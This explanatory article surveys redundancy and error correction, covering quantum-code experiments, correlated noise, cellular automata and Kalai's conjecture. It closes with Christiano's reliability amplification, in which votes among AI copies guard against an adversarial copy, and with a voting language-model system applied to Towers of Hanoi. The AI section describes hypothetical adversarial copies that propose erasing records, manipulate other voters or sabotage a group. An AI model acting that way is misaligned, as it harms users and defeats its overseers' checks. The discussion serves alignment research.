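A fit to the three rates gives a Λ of about 12, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 15. The last row is the least certain because it records only three failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Even the top of that range is well under the distance-5 rate, so the larger code is clearly better, but the exact improvement is uncertain. Λ also depends on the decoder. The same data give 11 with a second conventional decoder, and 7 and 8 with two neural networks trained only on simulated errors.

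A leaked ion can sit in any of six unwanted states, and gates that involve it spread errors to its neighbours until it is reset. The team was already swapping the roles of data and check qubits regularly, so most data qubits were soon measured and reset. They then added laser pulses that return leaked ions to the two qubit states. Each cycle of pulses recovers nearly half of the leaked ions, and three cycles reduce leakage by a factor of 6.5. The pulses take no extra time because they run while the machine is cooling and moving ions. Adding them cut the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5.

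A recovered ion may still hold the wrong value, but this is an ordinary error of a kind the code can correct. The remaining errors also looked close to what the theorem assumes, because check results were correlated only within a round or between neighbouring rounds.

Lavasani and colleagues then tested logical gates. The colour code lets a machine apply every Clifford gate qubit by qubit, without decoding. Clifford gates include the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates. The team applied random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford gates, followed by a final gate that should undo the whole sequence, and corrected errors after every seventh gate. Unencoded qubits had an error rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ per gate. Encoding at distance 3 lowered this only to 7 × 10⁻⁴, but distance 5 lowered it to 7 × 10⁻⁵. The resulting Λ is about 9, though it could be as low as 5 or as high as 17. Distance 7 would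 have needed two blocks of 73 qubits each, more than Helios has.

An ordinary computer can simulate Clifford gates efficiently, so a useful quantum computer also needs the gates that consume magic states. Quantinuum has not yet shown that it can prepare these states in the colour code with errors that fall as the code grows, or that it can decode in real time during such a computation.

Logical gates in the surface code are at an earlier stage. A Chinese team demonstrated a complete set of logical Clifford gates on a superconducting chip, according to the Xinhua news report *Chinese scholars achieve a key breakthrough in quantum error correction* (Zhou and Wang, 4 December 2026). When the team moved a logical state from one part of the chip to another, the state's fidelity (how closely it matched the intended state) was between 0.84 and 0.91.

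### Experiments on IBM chips

Also in October 2026, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and other institutions tested the surface code on a 120-qubit IBM chip that outside users can reach over the cloud. A surface code has two distances, one for bit flips and one for phase errors, and they can differ if the patch of qubits is rectangular. Kan, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, kept one distance at 3 and raised the other from 3 to 6. Logical bit flips fell from 0.53% to 0.24% per round, and logical phase errors from 0.52% to 0.22%. Λ was 1.68 and 1.85, respectively.

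A quantum computer needs protection against both kinds of error, so both distances have to grow. Widening the patch from 3 to 5 in the other direction added qubits and gates that could fail, and the bit-flip rate rose from 0.53% to 1.24%. On these wider patches, Λ was only 1.37 for bit flips and 1.03 for phase errors. These figures imply a bit-flip rate of about 0.9% for a patch with distance 5 in both directions, higher than the rate at distance 3. The particular qubits in the wider patches may account for some of the increase, but the experiment does not show the chip operating below the threshold in the way Google's does.

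The benefit also faded with time. After 60 rounds, the distance-6 patch made errors about 2.5 times as often as at the start, and its advantage over distance 3 had shrunk from more than twofold to about 1.2-fold. Kan and colleagues found correlations between checks many rounds apart, which would fit a build-up of leakage, but their measurements could not confirm the cause. Google's chip removes leakage from its data qubits, which raised Λ by 35% in one comparison.

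In *LUCI on IBM Hardware*, Kim, Gicev and colleagues (2026) used another IBM chip and raised the code distance from 3 to 5 against one type of error at a time. The rate of that error fell by a factor of 1.58 for one type and 2.44 for the other. The smaller gain came from a patch that included a connection with an error rate of about 15%.

IBM's most publicised result of the year relied instead on error detection, in which the machine checks for signs of an error during a run and discards the run if it finds any. The result comes from *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), and IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced it on 30 July. In December 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described it as a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits that ordinary supercomputers could not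 reproduce.

The calculation produces random samples from a circuit designed to be hard to simulate. In the first version, the 70 qubits formed a line. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) explains that this layout soon allowed classical computers to calculate the exact probabilities of all the samples, which took about 159 hours on one graphics processor. Martiel and colleagues then revised the experiment to use 64 logical qubits in a ring, encoded in 76 physical qubits. Discarding the flagged runs had the same effect as making the two-qubit gates ten times more accurate, but only about one run in 2,600 remained.

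This method detects errors and retries, as in the chains described at the beginning, but it has no checkpoints, so every detected error sends the machine back to the start. With twice as many gates and the same error rate per gate, only about one run in seven million would survive. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the method from scaling indefinitely. The experiment also did not test whether a larger code makes fewer errors.

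### Why the margin matters

Google's and Quantinuum's machines both operate below the threshold, but they would need very different amounts of redundancy to become useful. A common target is a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² per round, which *The dynamic 4.8.8 Floquet code* (2026) describes as enough for about a trillion logical operations.

At distance 7, Helios has a logical error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so it must improve by a factor of five million. With a Λ of 12, this takes seven more steps of two, which brings the distance to 21. Google's chip starts at 1.43 × 10⁻³ and must improve by a factor of 1.4 billion. With a Λ of 2.14, that takes 28 steps and a distance of 63. The number of qubits grows with the square of the distance:

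| Target error rate per round | Λ = 12, colour code | Λ = 2.14, surface code |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | distance 9, 121 qubits | distance 27, 1,457 qubits |
| 10⁻⁹ | distance 15, 337 qubits | distance 45, 4,049 qubits |
| 10⁻¹² | distance 21, 661 qubits | distance 63, 7,937 qubits |

A thousand logical qubits at the strictest target would therefore take about 660,000 physical qubits in one case and 7.9 million in the other, not counting the qubits that prepare magic states.

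The closer a machine is to the threshold, the more it gains from better components. If Google halved its physical error rates, Λ would double, and by the scaling law the strictest target would require a distance of 33 and 2,177 qubits instead of 7,937. Small changes in Λ also matter more near the threshold. With another of Google's decoders, Λ is 2.04 instead of 2.14, and the logical qubit needs about 1,000 more physical qubits. For Helios, even if Λ fell to 7, the required distance would rise only from 21 to 23.

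The comparison leaves out speed, and Google's chip is much faster. A trillion rounds divided among a thousand logical qubits would take about 18 minutes at 1.1 microseconds per round. A round on Helios takes several milliseconds, so the same work would take more than a month.

All these distances also assume that Λ stays constant as the code grows and that there is no error floor, an error rate that larger codes can't reduce. When Google tested longer codes that correct only one type of error, rare bursts of errors caused a floor at about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times the target of 10⁻¹². The distance-7 runs on Helios total only 580,000 rounds, too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred million rounds.

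## Correlated faults

Google's error floor came from bursts that damaged many qubits at once. Redundancy works against faults that seldom coincide, so how much it can reduce errors depends on how often faults coincide.

### The floor set by a shared cause

Take again the case in which each copy errs 1% of the time and a tenth of these errors strike every copy together. Each copy then errs on its own about 0.9% of the time. A vote of three fails if the shared cause acts or if two copies err separately, which has a probability of about

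0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² ≈ 0.12%.

| Copies | Error of the vote, all errors independent | Error of the vote, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1007% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10002% |

When copies share some of their errors, three copies give nearly all the improvement that voting can offer. Only weakening the shared cause can bring the error rate below 0.1%. If one error in a hundred were shared instead of one in ten, voting could reach an error rate of 0.01% at best.

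### A weaker condition than independence

Redundancy can work even when faults are not fully independent. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) required only that, for any k given places in the machine, the probability that all k fail is at most ε^k. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek used the same condition for quantum circuits.

A bound on the probability that given components fail together is enough, because reliability proofs mostly work by counting the combinations of faults that could do harm. A majority vote of three copies fails only if at least two of them err. If each of the three pairs errs together with probability at most ε², the vote fails with probability at most 3ε², whatever other dependence there is between the copies. Independent faults of probability ε give almost the same figure, 3ε² − 2ε³.

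The condition allows faults to influence one another. It holds if a component's chance of failing never exceeds ε, whatever the other components have done, which is the requirement von Neumann suggested. It also allows small clusters of faults, but these can require a larger ε. If a single event knocks out two neighbouring components once in a million uses, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁶, so ε must be at least the square root of that, or 0.1%. The machine must then tolerate an error rate of 0.1%, even if its components hardly ever fail singly.

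A shared cause that makes every copy fail does not satisfy the condition for any useful ε. If it acts 0.1% of the time, three copies all fail with probability at least 0.001, so ε³ must be at least 0.001 and ε at least 10%. For ten copies ε must be at least 50%, and for a hundred copies 93%. As the machine grows, the required ε approaches one and exceeds any threshold.

### Toom's rule

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells that update in step, each using its own state and the states of a few neighbours. All its connections are short, so it does not need the long, shuffled wiring that von Neumann had to assume was free of errors. A basic test is whether it can remember one bit. The cells start either all at 0 or all at 1, and most must keep that value despite faults.

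Andrei Toom found the first simple rules that pass this test. In the best-known one, each cell of a two-dimensional grid takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If the grid should hold 0s and faults have produced an island of 1s, the island fits inside a right-angled triangle with a vertical side on the left, a horizontal side at the bottom and a diagonal facing north-east.

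A cell on the diagonal has its northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle. Both are 0, so the cell becomes 0. A cell just left of the triangle may have a 1 to its east, but the cell itself and its northern neighbour are both 0, so it stays at 0. A cell just below the triangle may have a 1 to its north, but the cell itself and its eastern neighbour are both 0, so it also stays at 0. The triangle therefore never spreads beyond its left and bottom sides, while its diagonal moves inwards by one row at every step. A three-by-three square of 1s loses one cell, then two, three, two and one, and disappears after five steps. A w-by-w square takes 2w − 1 steps.

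The lopsided choice of neighbours is essential, as Gács explains in *Reliably computing cellular automata*, a set of lecture slides. If each cell instead followed the majority among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a large square island of 1s would never shrink without noise, because a corner cell and two of its neighbours make up three of the five votes. Random faults round off the corners, but the resulting disc of radius r shrinks at an average speed of only about 1/r. If the faults produce 1s with probability ε and never produce 0s, they also push the edge of the disc outwards at a speed of about ε. With an ε of 1%, any disc with a radius above about 100 cells grows, and the 1s eventually take over. Toom's rule withstands biased faults because it shrinks large islands as fast as small ones.

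New faults keep arriving while the rule erases old ones. Under the ε^k condition, the chance that faults fill k given places falls exponentially with k, while the time to erase an island grows only in proportion to its width, so large islands are too rare to build up. Gács makes this precise by sorting faults into levels. Most faults are isolated, a few form small clusters far from any others, fewer still form larger clusters even further apart, and so on. Each level slows the shrinking of the larger triangles slightly but doesn't stop it. The theorem needs only the ε^k condition, although this version of the proof assumes independent faults for simplicity.

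A finite grid eventually loses its stored bit, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's width, which makes long computations practical. Gács and John Reif replaced each cell of a one-dimensional computer with a square plane of copies. At every step, Toom's rule corrects errors in each plane, and then matching cells in neighbouring planes carry out one step of the computation. For a computation that uses S cells for T steps with a permitted error of δ, the planes need a width of only about log(ST/δ), so the number of copies per cell grows as the square of this logarithm.

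### Gács's automata in one dimension

The layered machine fills three dimensions, which Gács doubted was physically possible. Correcting errors generates heat, and a solid three-dimensional machine has no spare dimension through which to remove it. The design also needs all cells to stay exactly synchronized, however far apart they are.

In one dimension, simple voting does not seem to work. An island is a stretch of the line, and nothing near either end indicates which side is the island and which is the background. A vote among a cell and its two neighbours removes single wrong cells but leaves longer stretches unchanged. Gács estimated that, at an error rate of p, such a memory loses its contents after about 1/p² steps, or 10,000 steps at 1%. A standing conjecture was that every one-dimensional automaton in which any error is possible must lose the information about its starting state,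 however much redundancy it has.

Gács disproved the positive rates conjecture in 1986, using ideas from Georgii Kurdyumov. In his construction, cells form blocks that each act as one larger cell of the same automaton, and the larger cells form blocks in turn, at every level. Each level corrects errors that the level below misses, much as in a concatenated quantum code. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size, and the extra space and time grow as a power of the logarithm of that size.

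This machine has no protected parts. Its division into blocks exists only as data stored in the cells, so faults can damage the organisation that is supposed to correct them. The rule must keep rebuilding this organisation as well as restoring the data, which makes the construction and its proof very long. Gács assumed error-free encoding of the input and decoding of the answer, but only so that an outside observer can interpret the result, since the information stays encoded inside the machine.

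### Noise that links distant qubits

For quantum computers, the ε^k condition applies to amplitudes instead of probabilities. The combined amplitude of all the ways k given operations can go wrong must be at most ε^k.

Earlier proofs assumed that two qubits could disturb each other directly only while a gate was acting on both. In *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill (2006) allowed every pair of qubits to interact all the time, and allowed the environment to keep a memory of past events indefinitely. They proved that a threshold still exists if the strengths of each qubit's unwanted interactions with all the others add up to less than a fixed limit. For qubits arranged in D dimensions, this sum stays bounded as the machine grows if the interaction weakens with distance r faster than 1/r^D. On a flat chip, the number of qubits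 at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the interaction has to weaken faster than 1/r².

Because one such interaction can cause two faults at once, ε is proportional to the square root of the interaction's strength, as with the pairs of components above. The proof requires ε to be below about 10⁻⁵, so the total interaction strength must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. Aharonov and colleagues thought this limit far too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that all harmful combinations of faults reinforce one another.

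Preskill's *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing* (2012) extended the result to noise that acts on any number of qubits at once. Reliable computation is possible if, for every k, the noise terms that affect a given qubit together with k − 1 others have a total strength of at most α^k, where α is below about 10⁻⁵. A quantum computer can therefore tolerate noise that acts on many qubits together if the noise's strength falls fast enough with the number of qubits it affects. A machine that violates this condition may still work.

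### Systematic errors

Coherent errors are systematic errors, such as those caused by a gate that always rotates qubits slightly too far. They can behave differently from random errors even after a syndrome measurement has converted them into definite flips.

Many patterns of flips produce the same syndrome and have the same effect on the encoded data. If the errors are random, the probabilities of these patterns add up, but if they are coherent, the amplitudes add up first and the probability is the square of the total. A hundred patterns with an amplitude of 0.001 each have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 if the errors are random. If the errors are coherent, the total can be as much as 1 in 100 when the amplitudes all reinforce, or almost nothing when they cancel.

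In September 2026, Tamiya and Koashi proved in *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes* that the surface code and related codes have a threshold for coherent errors. If no qubit's unwanted rotation exceeds a fixed angle, the logical error falls exponentially as the code distance grows. Simulations had suggested this, but earlier proofs for these codes either required the angle to shrink as the code grew or included factors that might grow with the code. The new proof covers rotations that cause phase errors and assumes perfect syndrome measurements. Inserting random operations can also help by making coherent errors behave like random ones.

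Current hardware shows signs of coherent errors. Takou, Benito and colleagues (2026), in *Logical error estimation from syndrome data of surface-code experiments*, ran a small surface code on an IBM chip and found one check that signalled an error more than half the time. A plausible cause is a steady unwanted interaction between neighbouring qubits, because the problem went away when the team added pulses that cancel such interactions.

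### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that real noise may be correlated in a way that defeats error correction. He first proposed this in the mid-2000s and restates it in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026). Two qubits are entangled when separate descriptions of each cannot capture their joint state. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise randomises both together with a probability comparable to the rate of such errors in a two-qubit gate.

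The conjecture conflicts with standard noise models when two qubits become entangled indirectly. Suppose one gate links qubit 1 to qubit 2, another links qubit 2 to qubit 3, and a measurement of qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled. Each gate randomises its pair with probability t. In the standard model, the procedure randomises qubits 1 and 3 together only if both gates fail, which has probability t². If t is 0.5%, the standard model gives a probability of 0.0025%, whereas Kalai predicts one near 0.5%.

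Error-correcting codes rely on entanglement among many qubits, so the conjecture would make errors on most pairs coincide far more often than ε². Kalai proves that many qubits must then sometimes fail together. Suppose that each qubit errs 1% of the time, and that for every pair, half of one qubit's errors coincide with errors in the other. In a large machine, at least a quarter of the qubits must then err together at least 0.33% of the time. If errors were independent, the chance of this would fall exponentially with the number of qubits. Randomising a quarter of the qubits flips about an eighth of all the qubits, more than the roughly 10% that the toric code can tolerate even with perfect checks.

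Kalai offers no physical mechanism for his conjecture. He arrived at it by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail, and he did not think it alone should change anyone's opinion of quantum computers. Critics object that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that it does not have to, because the physical processes that create entanglement also create correlated noise.

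Preskill asked sceptics to explain why no engineer could ever build a machine that meets his condition, and how nature could permit reliable classical computers but not quantum ones. Kalai doubts that many-qubit noise in physical systems weakens as rapidly as Preskill's condition requires. But he has also helped to narrow the range of noise that could prevent reliable quantum computing, by proving with Greg Kuperberg that quantum computers can tolerate even noise that spreads from qubit to qubit.

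The accuracy of a quantum circuit usually falls with the number of gates as it would if errors were independent. Kalai points out that this measures only how often a run has no errors, not how many qubits err when errors occur. Takou and colleagues used models containing only local errors to decode data from Google and IBM chips. Estimating the models' error rates from the data typically reduced logical errors by 5% to 10%, but the team did not test whether adding correlated errors would improve the models further.

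The low logical error rates on Quantinuum's Helios are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Its unencoded qubits err about once in 1,000 two-qubit gates. If mass failures scrambled the encoded data even once in 10,000 rounds, a tenth of that rate, the data would come out wrong in about one round in 20,000, which is ten times the rate measured at distance 7. Mass failures at anything near the gate error rate are therefore unlikely, though the measurements do not strictly refute the conjecture, which does not specify an exact rate.

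A direct test would need only three or four qubits. An experimenter would entangle two qubits directly and then indirectly, run each process on sixteen known input states, and work out from the outputs how often both qubits become random together. As of September 2026, Kalai considered the question open. He also agreed that a critic was fair to predict that few laboratories would spend time on an effect they consider so unlikely.

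### Particle impacts on superconducting chips

Cosmic rays and traces of radioactive material are a well-established source of correlated errors. They send energetic particles through superconducting chips, and a single particle can disable many qubits. Kalai does not count cosmic rays as evidence for his conjecture, but they violate the same assumption. *Q3DE* (2025), which proposes a computer architecture for coping with these bursts of errors, compares them to the soft errors that cosmic rays cause in ordinary memory chips.

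McEwen, Faoro and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving catastrophic error bursts from cosmic rays in large arrays of superconducting qubits*, measured error bursts on 26 qubits of a Google processor. Every 100 microseconds, they set all the qubits to 1, the higher-energy state, waited a microsecond, and counted how many had dropped to 0. Normally about four had. In one burst the count jumped to about 24 and took about 25 milliseconds to return to normal, long enough for thousands of error-correction cycles. Bursts occurred every ten seconds on average.

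A particle can deposit billions of times more energy in the chip than a qubit holds. The energy spreads as vibrations, which break up the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor. The loose electrons, called quasiparticles, cross the thin junction in each qubit and absorb the qubit's energy. The damage starts in one spot and spreads over the chip within about a millisecond.

If every burst destroyed the encoded data, one burst every ten seconds would cause a logical error about once in nine million cycles, however large the code. That rate is about 100,000 times the common target of 10⁻¹² per cycle. At Google's cycle time, meeting the target would require no more than one destructive burst every 13 days.

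Google's engineers responded by changing the junctions. Quasiparticles need more energy in a thin aluminium film than in a thick one, so a junction with a very thin film on one side acts as a barrier to them. *Resisting high-energy impact events through gap engineering in superconducting qubit arrays* (McEwen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with strong and weak barriers in a checkerboard pattern. The team detected 154 impacts in 100 minutes of measurements, about one every 40 seconds. The weakly protected qubits failed together, but the strongly protected ones lost energy no more often than usual. The team concluded that, with the redesign, such impacts were no longer an obstacle to quantum computing.

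That conclusion was premature. Google's next processor had the barriers, but bursts still kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle in its repetition code, a simple code that corrects only one type of error. The bursts now came about once an hour and lasted about a millisecond. One destructive burst an hour corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per cycle, close to the observed minimum.

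Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, measured both energy loss and phase errors, and found phase errors that the earlier test had missed because it measured only energy loss. Even when quasiparticles cannot cross a junction, their presence nearby lowers the qubit's frequency by up to 3 megahertz. A shift of 1 megahertz turns the phase through a full circle in one microsecond, about the length of an error-correction cycle. The team detected a burst every 71 seconds on average, about a tenth of the rate on similar chips without the barriers. A typical burst affected 15 of the 60 qubits, but about once every 22 minutes one affected more than half.

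The frequency shifts change slowly, so a well-timed pulse can reverse the phase halfway through an operation and cancel most of the error. When the team deliberately shifted all the qubits by 2 megahertz, the share of checks that signalled an error rose by about 35 percentage points with the original circuit and by 5 with the improved one. Bursts from real impacts lasted about 10 microseconds instead of a millisecond. During those first 10 microseconds, the quasiparticles still have enough energy to cross the barrier, and the pulses do not help.

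As of August 2025, Kurilovich and colleagues had demonstrated this remedy only for the repetition code and warned that it might not carry over directly to other codes. They judged that superconducting processors would need further hardware protection, such as traps that absorb the vibrations or draw quasiparticles away from the junctions.

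## Christiano's 2016 proposal for amplifying the reliability of AI systems

In October 2016, Paul Christiano tried to apply redundancy to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. His components were calls to an AI system that makes judgements, and he worried that the system might occasionally act against its users. He gave the name "reliability amplification" to the task of combining many calls into a system that fails less often. He later included his post on it in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a series on the Alignment Forum.

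### How failures compound from round to round

The proposal was part of a larger plan for training AI systems to do work that people cannot easily judge. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano described how a person can combine many calls to a weak system to do the work of a stronger one. Suppose a system cannot correctly answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Developers then train a new system to imitate the person and the weak system working together, so that one fast call replaces several slow ones. They repeat the process using calls to the new system.

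The chance of failure grows with every round, because one bad reply can spoil the combined answer. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in the French AI safety centre's textbook, gives the example of a system that misbehaves 1% of the time. Combining ten of its decisions, all of them essential, raises the failure rate to 9.6%. If the next system learns this behaviour faithfully and developers combine ten of its decisions, the rate reaches 63%, and after a third round it is above 99.99%.

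Larger combinations go wrong after fewer rounds. Christiano assumed that a call takes one second and that a combination has one day to respond, which is enough for 86,400 calls in a row. If every call had to succeed and the system failed once in a million calls, the combination would fail 8% of the time.

### A vote among three copies

Christiano modelled an AI system as a random draw that gives a copy that behaves safely on every input with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The adversary may do anything, like the arbitrarily faulty units in flight computers. He aimed to use many draws to build a system of similar ability that is much less likely to behave like an adversary.

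In his construction, three copies discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves or rejects every proposal, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are safe, the chosen action is safe. If two or more are adversaries, the method fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². The difficult case is a single adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the adversary's a third of the time, giving a total failure rate of about ε, no better than using one copy. The vote helps only if safe copies can recognise bad proposals better than chance. Even a small advantage might be enough, because each group of three can act as a single copy in a larger vote.

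### Questions with many acceptable answers

A logic gate has one correct output for any given inputs, so copies that work correctly always agree, but two safe AI systems can give different acceptable answers. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Three copies give three different answers 97% of the time. More copies do not help, because the bad answer is as common as each good one, so any rule that only counts matching answers will choose it 1% of the time.

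Taking the most common answer can even make the system less reliable. Suppose that copies give the bad answer 10% of the time and spread the other 90% evenly over about 100 good answers. Each good answer then comes up about 0.9% of the time, so a plurality vote among a few hundred copies will almost always choose the bad one.

Approval voting replaces the open question with a yes-or-no question about each proposal. For example, suppose three copies are planning how to move a company's customer records to a new database. One proposes an overnight move with the system offline, and another proposes running both databases side by side for a week. The third is an adversary and proposes erasing the old records before anyone has checked the new ones. The three plans differ, so none has a majority. But if the copies vote on whether each plan is acceptable, the two safe copies approve both good plans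 and reject the bad one. Each good plan then gets at least two approvals, and the bad plan gets only the adversary's.

This works only if the copies are good judges. Suppose that safe copies always approve good plans, that the bad plan fools each of them with probability q, independently, and that the adversary approves only its own plan. If it fools one safe copy, all three plans tie, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If it fools both, it wins outright. Its chance of winning is therefore

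(1/3) × 2q(1 − q) + q² = (2q + q²)/3.

When 1% of copies are adversaries, the whole procedure fails 0.03% of the time if the safe copies are perfect judges and 0.24% of the time if q is 10%. When q reaches about 41%, the vote is no better than a single copy. If safe copies approve everything, the vote fails nearly 3% of the time. So yes-or-no questions help where judging a plan is easier than writing one.

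### Further conditions

In a task with several steps, the group may choose a plan that only one copy knows how to finish. For example, if the group chooses to run the two databases side by side, perhaps only the copy that proposed this knows what should happen at the end of the week. If that copy fails, the other two cannot finish the job. Christiano proposed that the copies agree on a shared version of the plan and its reasoning, detailed enough for any of them to continue. This problem does not arise in a logic circuit, because the next gate needs only the voted bit.

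The copies must also have roughly equal abilities. An adversary much cleverer than the others might persuade them to accept a bad plan. Even if it could not, it could use its vote to choose whichever of the two good plans is more likely to fail in a way the others cannot foresee. Using three copies increases this risk, because the chance that at least one is an adversary is about 3ε.

Discussion and voting also take time that each copy could have spent on the question, so the procedure makes the system more reliable but less capable. Christiano nevertheless added approval voting to ALBA, his prototype code for this kind of training, and moved the problem from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement.

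### Whether voting can keep up

ALBA applies the vote just before it combines calls into a stronger system. In the best case, where safe copies always reject the adversary's proposal, this produces a threshold like those in earlier constructions. With ten essential decisions per round, the failure rates are:

| Rounds | Start at 1%, no voting | Start at 1%, with voting | Start at 5%, with voting |
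|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 0.0002% | 39% |

Failures become rarer with every round if the starting rate is below about 3.5%, and more common if it is above that. These figures assume that training reproduces the combination's behaviour exactly. Christiano noted that the learning procedure and the people involved also limit how reliable the system can become. In this example, if training added new failures at a rate above about 0.85% per round, the failure rate would keep rising whatever its starting value. Von Neumann's 0.73% limit for triplicated circuits arises in a similar way, because in both cases each round adds new errors and multiplies old ones.

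Christiano expected the copies to be imperfect judges. In that case, a vote divides a small failure rate by some constant R instead of reducing it to about 3ε². Suppose that each vote also costs an amount of capability Δ, and that each round of combining calls adds capability Δ′ but multiplies the failure rate by R′. Repeating the two steps improves both capability and reliability only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

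If q is 10%, a vote makes failures about 4.8 times rarer. Offsetting a tenfold increase in failures then takes about one and a half votes per round, so each round must add at least one and a half times as much capability as a vote removes. Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores instead of by imitation, already has some protection against random failures. If an overseer gives scores between 0 and 1 and fails 1% of the time, the average score for an action changes by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still gets a low average score.

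### Failures that an input triggers

Reliability amplification deals with failures that affect copies at random, not with inputs that make every copy fail. If a system has a 1% chance of failing on any question, a vote among three copies can reduce this to 0.03%. If it instead always fails on the same 1% of questions, voting leaves its failure rate at 1%.

In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that the scheme makes failure more likely on questions where the system usually fails, as any majority vote does when the copies err more than half the time. A second objection was that combining three identical agents is useless. Christiano answered that his definition requires a safe copy to be safe on every input. He treated reducing the number of dangerous inputs as a separate problem, security amplification.

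The first reader also asked how a failure could be total yet unrelated to the input. In a later post, Christiano used himself as an example. One day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, but a large group of his copies would rarely contain more than one in that state. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, ten copies who heard it would all do so. Repeated calls to one language model with the same prompt differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text. Voting can reduce errors caused by that randomness, but not errors that the prompt reliably triggers.

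For security amplification, Christiano proposed dividing each input into small pieces so that no copy of the system sees the whole. If a particular phrase makes the system fail, one copy could read a single word while others worked with descriptions of the sentence's meaning. A copy might still think of the phrase by accident, but that would be a random failure, which reliability amplification could handle. Christiano later concluded that this technique could not work on its own. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong some years later found only one passing reference to the technique or the problem in the previous three years.

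### Criticism and later work

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, argued that a system built from safe parts is not necessarily safe. People who follow rules for manipulating symbols can together run a program that none of them understands, and their good intentions have no effect on what it does. Voting cannot prevent this, because no individual has failed. The designer of a logic circuit ensures that correct gates together compute the right function, but a group of AI systems that divides up a problem has no such guarantee.

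Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could jointly do something harmful. His approach depended on finding ways to combine them that avoided this, and he hoped to settle the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks. By then, he had also become pessimistic about training a reliable system by comparing the predictions of a very large number of models. He saw more promise in verifying systems and examining how they work internally.

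The same year, Christiano offered money for the best objections to his approach. *Prize for probable problems* lists awards including $5,000 to Wei Dai, partly for arguments about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in small pieces, and $3,000 to Eric Langlois for an argument about security amplification.

Richard Möhn ran experiments to find out whether training needs a separate step for reliability. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to take existing code for iterated amplification, deliberately make the overseer fail, and measure how often the whole system failed. Christiano funded the work. In the first experiments, which used a tiny model and easy tasks, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. This suggests that training can average out some random mistakes without a vote. Möhn cautioned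 that such small experiments offered few insights and that his own errors had made some of the results useless. He left alignment research in 2020.

CeSIA illustrates reliability amplification with three instances of the same language model diagnosing a patient. The system accepts any diagnosis that at least two of them give. This is easier than voting on plans, because a patient's symptoms often have one correct explanation. But all three instances see the same symptoms, which could mislead them all. CeSIA also suggests checking the diagnosis with a separate algorithm or a rule-based system, which may not share the model's weaknesses.

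## A million-step puzzle solved by voting language models

Christiano's votes needed judges because two safe systems can give different acceptable answers. When every step has a single right answer, a program can count identical replies instead. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reported a test of this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Their system, MAKER, made 1,048,575 dependent moves without an error. Without voting, the small language model it used would probably have gone wrong within a few thousand moves.

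### The collapse at eight disks

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed without changing the rules.

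In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had to give the whole solution in one reply, with 25 attempts for each number of disks. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks but almost zero with about eight or more. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

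Compounding errors alone would make the success rate fall steeply as disks are added. With an error rate of 0.5% per move, a model would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, eight disks 28% and ten disks 0.6%. But a constant error rate does not fully explain the failures, because Claude made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

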